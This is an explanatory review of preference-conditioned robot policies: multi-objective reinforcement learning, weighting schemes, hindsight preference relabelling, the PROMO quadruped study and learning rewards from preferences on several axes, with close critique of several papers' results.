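# Preference-conditioned robot policies that adapt online to user-specified goals

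## What is a preference-conditioned robot policy?

A preference-conditioned robot policy is a single learned controller that takes as input both what the robot senses and a description of what its user wants. Changing the description changes how the robot moves, without retraining. Engineers build such policies because people disagree about how a robot should do a job, and one person's preferences shift from hour to hour. Training a separate controller for every preference would quickly become impractical.

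Suppose a home robot carries a full mug of tea from the kitchen to a table, past someone sitting in the way. The *state* is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at one instant, such as the joint angles, the tilt of the mug and the position of the person. The robot responds with an *action*, typically a target for each joint. The state changes, and the cycle repeats. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this cycle 50 times a second for a walking humanoid. At that rate, an eight-second trip across the room takes 400 actions. One complete trip is a *rollout*.

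The *policy* is the function that picks the action. It is written π(a|s), the probability of action a given state s. The robot never has the whole state, only camera images and joint readings, so many papers write π(a|o), where o is the observation. Here s can stand for either.

A *reward* is a number that scores each step. For the mug, a designer might add a little for progress towards the table, subtract a lot for spilled tea, and subtract something for passing close to the person. The *return* adds these up over the rollout, usually with a discount γ slightly below 1 on later steps:

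R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead (two seconds at 50 steps per second) counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for a policy that maximizes expected return.

The trouble is that the designer had to decide how many seconds saved are worth how many centimetres of distance from the person. That exchange rate goes into the policy during training and stays there. A preference-conditioned policy leaves it open:

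π(a|s, w)

The network and its parameters stay the same for everyone. Only w differs.

w can take several forms. The most literal is a list of *preference weights*, non-negative numbers that set how much each objective matters and by convention sum to one, such as 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for smoothness. *PCHC* (2026) trains one humanoid policy that takes such weights to balance conflicting objectives, such as speed and energy use. Leng and colleagues weigh following a joystick against yielding to a person's push (their two main weights sum to two, a difference of convention).

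The preference w can also be text, with one field in the prompt for the task and another for the preference. Or w can be a style code, a short list of unlabeled numbers. *TacStyle* (2026) arranges these codes so that the distance between two of them corresponds to the difference between the resulting movements, and a language model picks a code based on what the user says.

A preference can also be given as a target score. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large robot model from the company Physical Intelligence whose prompt can contain the line "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5." Quality is scored from 1 to 5. Speed is a duration in time steps, so a larger number means a slower run. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, 8000 sets a target of 160 seconds. The model also accepts goals as images of how the scene should look a few seconds from now.

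Whatever its form, w selects among behaviours the policy can already produce. If nothing in training resembled slow, level carrying, there may be no setting of w that produces it.

### Goals and preferences

A *goal* is the outcome a user wants, such as a mug on the table, and a *preference* is how the user wants the robot to reach it, such as slowly and with the handle outward. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for household manipulation, defines preferences as independent of goals, so a preference determines which of the movements that complete the task the robot should use.

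A policy can complete a task without satisfying the user's preference about how to do it, so a test that checks only completion can miss the failure. Li and colleagues gave six existing policies tasks with a preference attached. None had been trained on such preferences. The strongest, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about path or speed, and 100% of those with a preference about technique, such as how to grip or place an object. Its score for satisfying the preferences was about 25 out of 100 in both groups. This score is an average of graded marks, not the percentage of runs that satisfied the preference.

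But a preference about how to do a task can easily blur into a new goal. One user profile in the benchmark describes someone who likes to protect table surfaces. The task is still "put the mug on the table", but the robot should put it on a coaster. The benchmark seems to treat such preferences as part of the goal. On profile tasks, π0.5 succeeds only 19% of the time, and each of the six policies' success rates equals its preference score, as one would expect if missing the preference already counts as failing the task.

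Other researchers draw the line between task and preference elsewhere. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats "Put the can into the shelf" as a preference, even though the policy had learned to put cans in the bin. Most people would call that a different task. Following a preference can also make the robot fail its task, as when one of the scripted users in *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) likes objects set down just outside the permitted zone.

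As a workable rule, a wish is a preference if a run that ignores it would still count as having done the job. For the coaster, that depends on how much the owner cares about the table. A limit such as "never press on a person with more than a set force" is a *hard constraint*, which is distinct from both goals and preferences, and no preference may override it.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers used goals as inputs to reinforcement learning systems before they used preferences. Reinforcement learning often uses a *value function*, V(s), which estimates a policy's expected return from state s onwards. An ordinary value function covers only one goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan, Gregor and Silver, 2015) added the goal as a second input, V(s, g), so that one network could estimate values for many goals, including some not seen in training.

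A second idea, from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017), made such networks much easier to train. The method stores each rollout a second time under a goal that the robot reached, so failed attempts become useful training data. Suppose the robot aims for the centre of the table but leaves the mug near the edge. The rollout earns no reward for the original goal, but the stored copy is a successful example of placing the mug near the edge.

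Replacing g with w gives a preference-conditioned policy. π0.7 also uses a method close to relabelling. Ai and colleagues label recorded episodes with their actual length, a quality score and any mistakes, so clumsy recordings go into training as examples of clumsy work. At run time, the engineers ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. A version trained without these labels did worse on every task in the comparison, most clearly in successes per hour.

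### How such policies learn

In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to favour actions that raised the return. This takes many attempts, so most of them happen in simulation. Leng and colleagues, for example, ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. *Imitation learning* fits the policy to demonstrations without using a reward, so that the policy is likely to choose the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state.

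Imitation can fail when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half carry a mug to the left of a seated person and half to the right, a policy that averages their movements steers the robot into the chair. *Diffusion policies* avoid this by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps until one movement remains, either left or right. *Flow policies* also start from random numbers, but learn which direction to move them at each step. π0.7 takes five such steps to produce 50 future actions.

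π0.7 is also a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Developers make a VLA by adapting a network already trained on images and text to turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. π0.7 has about five billion parameters, including 860 million in the part that generates movement.

None of this explains where a reward comes from when nobody can write it down. People struggle to say what number a robot should get for passing a person politely, but they can usually watch two rollouts and say which they liked better. *TacStyle* notes that much of the earlier work on adapting robots to their users relied on demonstrations and comparisons of this kind.

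The standard way to turn such answers into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each rollout has a hidden score r, and that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two behaviours with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a behaviour that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make a person's recorded choices most probable. A *reward model* is a learned function that assigns such scores to new behaviour.

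The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. This difference measures how reliably someone picks A, which is not quite the same as how much they care. A user with a mild but perfectly consistent preference for the slow route will produce a large difference. The model also assumes that the scores stay the same between questions, which is doubtful if the user gets tired or their circumstances change.

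### Three things called "online"

Papers say that a robot "adapts online" when they mean quite different events, with costs that run from milliseconds to months.

The least demanding form of online adaptation is for a person to change the input. The parameters stay fixed, the robot needs no new data, and the policy reads the new w at its next step, at most 20 milliseconds later at 50 steps a second. Leng and colleagues tried this in 12-second simulated runs, changing the weight on commanded motion every 4 seconds, and the walking changed smoothly without loss of stability. Their tests on the real humanoid compare fixed settings. *PCHC* claims that priorities can shift in real time on hardware too. A large VLA reacts a little more slowly. π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 actions before it switches to a newly computed batch, so on a robot running at 50 steps a second, a changed prompt would take up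 to about half a second, plus computing time, to have an effect. Most of the data and computing goes into the earlier training run, which has to cover the whole range of w.

Sometimes the robot has to infer w from feedback. The user says "careful", pushes the arm away, or picks one of two rollouts, and the robot updates its estimate of what the user wants without changing the policy. The update can take little computation, and the main limit is how much feedback the user is willing to give. In an idealised case, the robot starts out thinking its user is equally likely to be hurried or cautious. It then asks the user to choose between pairs of rollouts, where a cautious user would score the slower one 1 point higher than the faster one and a hurried user would score it 1 point lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the user picks the slower rollout once, the probability that they are cautious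 rises from 50% to 73%. A second such choice raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. Real preferences have more than two possible values and real questions are less clean, so the robot would normally need more answers.

Changing the policy's own parameters is much slower. Most humanoid policies are trained before deployment and stay frozen afterwards, according to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026). The survey distinguishes a fast loop, in which the robot acts over milliseconds to seconds with everything fixed, from a slow loop, in which experience updates the system over hours to months. *PrefPI* (2026), for example, updates the policy in repeated rounds. In each round, the policy generates a batch of rollouts, the user selects the better ones, and the policy trains on the selection.

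Corrections can also drive the updates. *Who Taught the Robot That?* has a scripted user take over when a simulated robot heads for the wrong gap in a wall, and the policy learns from the intervention. The network has only two hidden layers of 256 units, so the experiment is little evidence of the resources a model with billions of parameters would need to learn this way. A preference learned into the parameters stays until further training or some deliberate procedure removes it, whereas one supplied through w disappears when someone resets w.

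### Home robots in 2026

Companies are offering humanoid robots for housework, though people still steer some of them remotely. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X opened pre-orders for its Neo at the end of October 2025, and a 1X employee in a VR headset guides the robot through jobs it has not learned. Maule's *Have your say* gives Neo's price as around $20,000 and describes a San Francisco pilot in which Tau Robotics rents out cleaning robots for $30 an hour. Physical Intelligence has documented preference-like inputs in its robot model π0.7, but the model is not a home product, and the company's engineers set the speed and quality values themselves in the tests. It is unclear whether the controllers in Tau's or 1X's robots take any such input.

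## How can one policy serve every weighting of several objectives?

A *multi-objective decision process* leaves the trade-off between objectives open during training. It has the same states, actions and physics as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but every step returns a list of rewards, one for each objective:

r(s, a) = [r₁(s, a), r₂(s, a), …, rₙ(s, a)]

Summing each reward entry over a rollout, with the usual discount, gives a list of returns. J(π) is the list of average returns over many rollouts of policy π. A policy for carrying tea might have J = (7, 3), where 7 is the average return for speed and 3 is the average return for gentleness.

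### Comparing policies that have several scores

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy at (7, 3) dominates one at (6, 3), so a user who cares only about speed and gentleness has no reason to pick the second. Neither of two policies at (7, 3) and (3, 7) dominates the other, so the choice depends on the user. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable scores that no achievable policy dominates.

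Nobody can compute the true front for a walking robot, so researchers approximate it by testing a finite number of policies and keeping those that no other tested policy dominates. Training may still have missed better policies.

*Hypervolume* condenses such a set into one number. Each score forms a box with a reference point that is worse than everything in the set, and hypervolume is the area (or volume, with more objectives) that the boxes cover together. For the scores (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), with a reference point of (−1, −1), the boxes cover 37 units. Without the middle score they cover 21. Hypervolume therefore rises when policies get better and also when they fill a gap. It depends on the units and on the reference point, and it ignores which weights produced which score, so a policy whose preference input had been scrambled could still have a high hypervolume.

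### What a weighted sum misses

*Linear scalarization* turns the list of rewards into a single reward by multiplying each entry by its preference weight and adding the results:

r_w = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

In *AMOR*, a paper on a motion controller for animated characters and robots, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) show that weighting the rewards at each step gives the same total as weighting the returns at the end. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train on the weighted reward r_w. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) write in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that linear weights are ubiquitous despite their limits, because they are simple to implement and easy to interpret.

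The main limit of weighted sums is that some compromises are never selected, even when no other option dominates them. Suppose a robot has three ways to carry the mug. Rushing scores (10, 0) on speed and gentleness, a moderate pace scores (4, 4), and crawling scores (0, 10). None of them dominates another. If the weight on speed is w, their weighted scores are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). At w = 0.5, rushing and crawling get 5 each and the moderate pace gets 4. Moving the weight in either direction raises one of the extremes above 5. So no weighting selects the moderate pace, and a user who slowly turns up the weight on speed sees the robot jump from crawling to rushing. If the moderate pace scored (6, 6) instead, it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

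The robot could instead toss a coin before each trip to decide whether to rush or go slowly. Its average would be (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4), so the moderate pace is not worth having if only long-run averages matter. But the coin toss doesn't help someone who wants a particular cup of tea to arrive fairly soon and mostly unspilled, because each trip is still either rushed or slow.

It is unclear how often real robots face this problem. Alegre and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks as evidence that the front in continuous robot control is typically convex, meaning it has no such dents. But they define the front as the points that some weighting selects, so their experiments were not designed to find exceptions. A plausible place to look for them is a robot with two good gaits and only an awkward one in between.

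Non-linear rules can select behaviours that lie in a dent. The *Tchebycheff* rule measures how far each behaviour falls short of an ideal score, here (10, 10), and picks the one with the smallest maximum weighted shortfall. With equal weights, rushing falls 10 short on gentleness, which counts as 5. The moderate pace falls 6 short on both objectives, which counts as 3, so the rule picks it. It does so for any weight on speed between 0.375 and 0.625. Training is harder with this rule because the largest shortfall over a whole rollout is not a sum of per-step rewards, so it does not fit directly into a standard algorithm. It also changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst one. Smoothed versions soften that change, and *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) is a recent example of work on them.

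A user could also set a minimum for one objective and ask for the best result on the other. "At least 3 for gentleness, then as fast as possible" selects the moderate pace. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) trains a single policy that takes such a minimum as input, for instance to use as little energy as possible at a chosen walking speed. If the reward at each step is the speed, a steady speed v gives a return of v/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 a target of 0.5 metres per second becomes a required return of 50. The method enforces the minimum with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that grows while the policy falls short. In the tea example this multiplier would behave much like a preference weight, so training might swing between rushing and crawling without settling on the moderate pace.

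Weighted sums are also sensitive to units. Measuring a cost in grams instead of kilograms multiplies it by 1,000, which has the same effect as multiplying its weight in the sum by 1,000. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares linear scalarization with DiME, a method that combines the objectives differently. It reports that in one case, a trade-off setting of 0.05 worked better than 0.01. After the researchers scaled up the cost of large actions, policies trained at 0.05 earned no task reward. On simulated humanoid walking and running, a version of DiME that takes the trade-off as an input found a front similar to that of separately trained policies.

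### Training one policy for all weightings

Most robot systems that take preference weights still combine the objectives linearly. *AMOR*, *PCHC* and Leng and colleagues' method all build on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and train policies in much the same way.

1. Draw the weights. For every rollout, the software picks a random w, usually in a way that makes every valid list of weights equally likely (a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 1).

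2. Run the policy with w held fixed. The policy receives w together with its observations, and the simulator records the full list of rewards. If w changed halfway, the return would mix the results of two preferences.

3. Estimate a value for each objective. A second network, the *critic*, predicts the return still to come, with a separate output for each objective. An action's *advantage* is how much better things went after it than the critic predicted. Each action gets one advantage for speed and another for gentleness.

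4. Combine the advantages by the weights. Suppose a burst of acceleration has an advantage of +2 for speed and −1 for gentleness. Under weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined advantage is 1.4 − 0.3 = +1.1. Under 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

5. Update the policy. PPO makes an action more likely if its combined advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also removes the incentive to change the action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one round.

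In this example, the update makes the burst of acceleration more likely for a hurried user and less likely for a cautious one. Because both users share a network, the network only has to learn once what both need, such as keeping the robot upright.

The evidence is mixed on whether this flexibility makes training harder. Alegre and colleagues trained for about five days per character on a single graphics card, with 8,192 simulated copies in parallel. Ordinary PPO with fixed, equal weights converged faster and still had a higher total reward when they compared the two. Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, increased the number of simulated robots from 8,192 to 16,384 to cover the range of preferences. Leng and colleagues, however, found that training with varied weights was more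 stable than training the same network with fixed ones, though they caution that the reward totals are not directly comparable.

Adding objectives makes it harder for training to cover the range of weightings. When all weightings are equally likely, the chance that a given objective gets more than half the weight is 1 in 2 with two objectives and 1 in 4 with three. With the seven objectives in *AMOR* it is 1 in 64, so the policy gets little practice at strongly favouring any one of them. According to Namura and colleagues, learning a good spread of behaviours becomes increasingly difficult with four or more objectives.

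Varied preferences can also interfere with other parts of training, such as the curriculum. Engineers often train legged robots on a *curriculum*, which moves a robot to rougher ground once it covers enough distance. A robot with a high weight on caution is meant to cover less distance, but the curriculum would count this as failure and send it back to easier ground. Namura and colleagues, whose robot carries loose boxes on its back, score each rollout on its walking progress and on how far the robot got before a box fell, then combine the two scores using that rollout's own weights.

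### Reusing experience across weightings

PPO discards each batch of experience after a few updates. This is practical with thousands of simulated robots, but much less so when experience is hard to collect. *Off-policy* algorithms store their experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. A simple preference-conditioned version still wastes data, because it uses each step to improve the policy only for the weighting under which that step was recorded.

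There is no physical reason for this restriction. A given tilt of the mug moves the tea the same way whatever the weights are. The weights affect which action the policy picks and how the rewards add up, and the software can redo the addition later.

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced an earlier method, envelope Q-learning, which shares what it learns between weightings. It learns *Q-values*, which estimate the list of returns that follows from taking a given action in a given state. When it updates the estimate for one weighting, it also searches the estimates for all the others and keeps the list that scores highest under the current weights. Suppose the method has found rushing, with returns of (10, 0), while training under weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An update for weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can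 use that result immediately, because rushing scores 6 under those weights and the moderate pace scores only 4. The paper also uses a generalized form of Banach's fixed-point theorem to prove that repeated updates of this kind converge.

However, envelope Q-learning assumes a short list of possible actions, and robot joints move continuously. To include it in a comparison, *Q-Pensieve* (2022) divides each action dimension into 5 or 11 bins. With five bins for each of 12 joints, a four-legged robot would have about 244 million possible actions. *Q-Pensieve*'s own method instead shares saved snapshots of earlier Q-values, and it beat the binned version of envelope Q-learning by a wide margin on both tasks tested.

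CAPQL (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) handles continuous actions directly. It feeds w to both the policy and the critics of Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, and adds a loss term meant to stabilize learning and widen coverage of the front. However, it trains each weighting only on data collected under that weighting. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2025) removes that restriction and leaves the rest of CAPQL unchanged.

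Their method is hindsight experience replay with preferences in place of goals. It copies each stored step and gives the copy a new weighting, but keeps the same observation, action and list of rewards. For example, a step that earned +3 for speed and −1 for gentleness is worth 2.2 under weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the copy's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the copy is worth 1.4.

Shianifar and colleagues choose the new weights in two ways. During a rollout, they draw weights near the original ones, and a setting κ controls how near. For an original weight of 0.7, κ = 10 typically moves it by about 0.14, and κ = 50 by about 0.06. At the end of the rollout, they add copies whose weights match what the robot achieved, so a run that turned out fast and rough becomes an example for a user who wants speed. An optional filter rejects new weights that fit the achieved returns poorly. Relabelling cannot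 supply every kind of example, because fast runs contain few of the situations a very cautious robot would encounter.

The tests covered six simulated movement tasks, each with two objectives, 300,000 training steps and five random seeds. Relabelling raised hypervolume on five of the six tasks and average utility across preferences on four. The humanoid improved most, with average utility rising from 323 to 1,613 and hypervolume from 0.52 million to 9.63 million. Hypervolume also rose from 1.33 million to 2.99 million on a two-legged walker and from 3.23 million to 4.54 million on a four-legged "ant". The gains on the hopper and the swimmer were not statistically significant. On the "half-cheetah", a flat two-legged runner, relabelling significantly reduced hypervolume, from 8.72 million to 5.99 million.

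Relabelling is worth trying, but it does not always help. The fronts it found were often wider but sparser. Shianifar and colleagues suggest relabelling less towards the end of training to fill the gaps. The idea is also older than their paper implies. De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, used PD-MORL, a 2023 algorithm that already applied hindsight replay to preferences.

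### PROMO: three weights for a walking robot

A reward for walking usually contains a dozen or more terms, many of which are there only to make the robot walk at all. An operator may well have a preference between speed and energy use, but hardly anyone has one about how evenly a robot should use its four feet. In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) build their controller for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, around this distinction.

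The operator sets weights for three objectives. *Tracking* rewards the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. *Stability* penalizes bouncing, rolling, pitching and tilting. *Efficiency* penalizes motor torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes of action. The remaining terms reward a long enough swing of each foot, penalize uneven use of the feet and pull the joints towards a normal posture. Their weight never changes:

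training reward = w₁ · tracking + w₂ · stability + w₃ · efficiency + fixed gait terms

Training ran on 4,096 simulated robots on flat ground, in rollouts of up to 20 seconds. Each of the three weights was at least 0.1, because a robot with no weight on tracking may never learn to walk. The critic has one output for each objective and none for the gait terms. It also receives information available only in simulation, such as the robot's exact velocity. A real robot has only its sensor readings, so the policy has to estimate velocity from recent ones.

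Equal weights do not give the objectives equal influence here, because Mousa and colleagues left the rewards on their usual scales. Engineers had already tuned those scales for walking, so weights of one third each reproduce the ordinary trade-off. When the team multiplied the stability and efficiency rewards by two to five, the robot walked worse and responded less well to the preference.

A policy can receive w and still largely ignore it. To discourage this, Mousa and colleagues add a loss that compares the policy's action probabilities in the same situation under two different weightings, w and w′:

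loss = −‖w − w′‖ · D(π(·|x, w), π(·|x, w′))

Here x is everything the policy receives apart from the preference, and D is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the loss pushes the distributions apart, and does so more strongly when the weightings are far apart. The loss encourages the robot to behave differently under different weights, but the weighted reward has to determine which behavior suits each weighting.

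It is unclear how much this loss helps. Mousa and colleagues measure the response to preferences as the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on it, averaged over the three objectives. A value of 1 would mean that more weight always brought a higher return. The correlation was 0.80 without the extra loss and 0.79 at the strength they chose, 0.00001, though falls dropped from 9.8% to 8.3% and hypervolume rose. A tenth of that strength raised the correlation to 0.88. Ten times the chosen strength cut it to 0.48 but produced the highest hypervolume in the comparison, so a policy can have a high hypervolume and still respond poorly to the user's preferences.

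The main simulation study tested 100 weightings, each on 1,024 robots for 20 seconds, with disturbances. The average correlation was 0.843, with 0.93 for efficiency, 0.83 for stability and 0.77 for tracking. Of the 100 behaviours, 67 were non-dominated within the set. For each of the other 33, another weighting did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, which an ideal policy would avoid. Ignoring differences of less than about 1% leaves 37 distinct behaviours.

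The robots fell in 7.5% of runs, mostly near the extreme weightings. One likely reason is that the test weights came from the full range, while every weight used in training was at least 0.1. Only 49% of the full range meets that minimum for all three weights, so about half of the test weightings were probably outside the training range. A developer could restrict the input to the training range, though Mousa and colleagues do not report how much that would reduce falls.

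In a separate comparison, the policy with balanced weights fell less often than the fixed-reward controllers (7.4% against 11.0% to 18.2%). It also followed commands best but had the worst efficiency score of the four controllers. Mousa and colleagues suggest that training on many trade-offs helped it learn a sturdier walk, but they have not tested this by varying the range of training weights.

The case for keeping the gait terms fixed is stronger. Mousa and colleagues trained versions that treated those terms in other ways:

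| Gait terms | Falls | Correlation with preference | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, outside the preference | 6.0% | 0.741 | 0.693 |
| Removed | 13.1% | 0.638 | 0.906 |
| Mixed into the three objectives | 16.5% | 0.699 | 0.626 |
| Offered as a fourth objective | 21.8% | 0.447 | 0.512 |

Removing the gait terms gave the best hypervolume but more than doubled the falls. Under efficiency-heavy weights, it also produced behaviour that was not viable as walking. Giving the operator a fourth weight to set was the worst option for both falls and control. Exposing more of the reward function is probably a poor way to offer users more choice.

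Mousa and colleagues tested one trained policy on a real Go2 without further training. They compared balanced weights with settings that gave 0.8 to one objective and 0.1 to each of the others. They ran each setting five times in each of three conditions, for 60 trials in all. In the replay condition, the robot received the same recorded commands every time. In the fast and slow conditions, a person steered with a joystick. The table shows how much each measure fell, relative to balanced weights, when the matching objective had a weight of 0.8.

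| Measure (objective with 0.8) | Replay | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per metre (efficiency) | 17.9% | 30.4% | 11.3% |
| Position error (tracking) | 24.2% | 25.5% | 38.7% |
| Peak tilt (stability) | 19.4% | 59.0% | 8.7% |

All nine changes go in the intended direction, which is good evidence that the preference input still works outside the simulator. The largest figures, which the paper's abstract reports, all come from the joystick conditions, where the commands differed between runs. The replay column is the fairer comparison, and its reductions of 18% to 24% are still useful. Each condition had five trials, and Mousa and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

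The gains also had side effects. In the replay condition, the tracking setting used 36% more energy per metre than balanced weights. In the slow condition, the stability setting had a velocity error of 2.2 metres per second, compared with 0.33 for balanced weights. The larger error is more than twice the highest forward speed commanded in training, and is hard to reconcile with how little the robot tilted.

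The weights stayed fixed within every rollout, in training and in all reported tests. The experiments therefore show that an operator can choose a setting before a run, but not what happens if the operator changes it while the robot is trotting.

### Earlier and later work on real robots

Mousa and colleagues describe PROMO as, to their knowledge, the first real-robot demonstration of "semantic preference-conditioned" multi-objective reinforcement learning, where "semantic" means that the weights refer to things an operator understands. At least three earlier projects come close, and the paper cites none of them.

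In 2024, de Heuvel and colleagues transferred a preference-conditioned navigation policy to two wheeled robots. Users could trade off path length, distance from a person and similarity to a demonstrated route. The weights for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions stayed fixed at one. PROMO similarly separates user preferences from fixed terms. In 2025, Alegre and colleagues adjusted weights directly on a two-legged robot with 20 joints. Their seven objectives include lower-body tracking and smoothness, which an animator would understand better than a homeowner would.

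The most direct precedent for PROMO is work by Leng and colleagues, who reported hardware tests of their humanoid in October 2025. Its two main objectives, following a joystick and yielding to a push, are both meaningful to an operator. With all the weight on yielding, about 10 newtons was enough to lead the robot along, while their baseline controller needed more than 25. PROMO's simulation study is more thorough than Leng and colleagues' tests, and PROMO may well be the first such system on a four-legged robot with its three objectives, but the broader claim to be first does not hold up.

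Some of this work also goes further than PROMO by changing the weights during a movement. To make their robot perform a double pirouette, Alegre and colleagues weighted velocity heavily at the start, so that the robot built up enough spin, and gave smoothness a higher weight at the end. Finding these weights took about a day of experiments on the robot, whereas retraining for each attempt would have taken five.

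In a paper also from October 2026, Namura and colleagues automated the adjustment. They first trained a policy for the Go2 with weights on walking and on keeping the boxes in place, holding the weights fixed within each rollout as usual. They then froze the policy and trained a second network to choose the weights every 0.08 seconds from the robot's joint and motion sensors. In an example run on a 44% slope, the weight on the boxes was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, between 0.5 and 0.7 as it set off on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down.

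In 80 real-world trials with two or three boxes, the robot completed 68 without falling or dropping anything, compared with 54 of 80 for a controller with a fixed reward. So a policy trained with constant weights can cope with frequent changes, at least when the network making the changes has learned how to make them. However, that second network chooses whatever weights get the boxes across, without taking a user's wishes into account. It is also unclear how much the frequent adjustment adds. Namura and colleagues acknowledge that a single well-chosen weighting was competitive overall in simulation, though finding it required trying many weightings under the test conditions.

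## How can a policy follow preferences given as words, styles or target scores?

Preference weights cover only objectives that an engineer programmed before training. Speed and motor torque are easy to program, but someone at home may care whether the robot handled the toast hygienically or set the table formally enough for guests, and nobody has a formula for either.

People can compare two rollouts for hygiene, demonstrate a gentle wipe, or say what they want. Researchers have used these abilities to build policies that take target scores, style codes or text as input. These policies don't need a hand-written reward, but they do need data that connects the input to movements.

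### Asking for a score

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name the qualities that matter. An annotator watches two complete rollouts side by side, types labels, called *axes*, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and picks the better rollout on each. The more usual question of which rollout is better overall can be hard to answer. If one robot grabs the toast with its gripper and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, the overall choice is close to arbitrary, but the choice on hygiene is obvious.

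A reward model learns from these choices by applying the Bradley–Terry model to each axis separately:

reward loss = −Σₖ log sigmoid(r(Aₖ | k) − r(Bₖ | k))

Aₖ is the rollout the annotator preferred on axis k, and Bₖ is the other one. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the model scores the preferred rollout 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if the preferred rollout scores 1 lower. Training averages the loss over all pairs except ties.

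The reward model is a vision-language network with four billion parameters. It receives a question such as "What is the score for speed?" along with camera images from the rollout. Because the axis is named in ordinary text, training on "fast" can also help the network score "speed".

Next, the reward model scores every rollout in the dataset on a chosen set of K axes. The policy then learns by imitation to reproduce each rollout's actions from the robot's state and that rollout's scores:

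policy loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, score₁, …, score_K)

The sum runs over the time steps t, and the policy also receives the names of the axes. Clumsy rollouts stay in the data, labeled with their low scores. At run time, the user asks for high scores, and the policy imitates the kind of rollout that received them.

Raw scores would be awkward targets because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores. One axis might run from 0 to 3 and another from 20 to 90, so a target of 5 would be too high for the first and too low for the second. Torne and colleagues therefore standardize each axis by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation, so that 0 means an average rollout and 2 means a very good one. A prompt containing "Blue bowl: -0.5, Orange bowl: 2.0, Yellow bowl: -0.3" sends a cube to the orange bowl. A user could still ask for a score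 of 6 when no rollout came close to it, and Torne and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose sensible targets by hand.

The procedure can be repeated by having people compare the new policy's rollouts and then retraining both networks. As the robot got better at folding shorts, people began labeling rollouts by wrinkles and alignment instead of by whether each fold had happened.

The team tested the method on six tasks. On a real robot arm, starting from π0.5, the policy set a table, moved toast to a plate, folded shorts and put a cube into one of three bowls. In simulation, it sorted a loaf of bread and a can into boxes in the right order, and placed a square nut on a peg. The table shows success rates on the real robot, from about 20 rollouts per task for each method.

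| Training method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Also imitate successful rollouts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preferences, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Preferences on several axes | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

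The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points (75% against 37%) is the average over the four real tasks, although the abstract attributes it to all six. The cube task also inflates the gain, because the other policies seem to have had no input naming the bowl and scored at about chance level. Without that task the gain is 33 points, which is still large. In simulation, the method successfully sorted the bread and the can in 84% of runs, against 79% for the better of the two overall-preference policies. This difference is within the margin of error.

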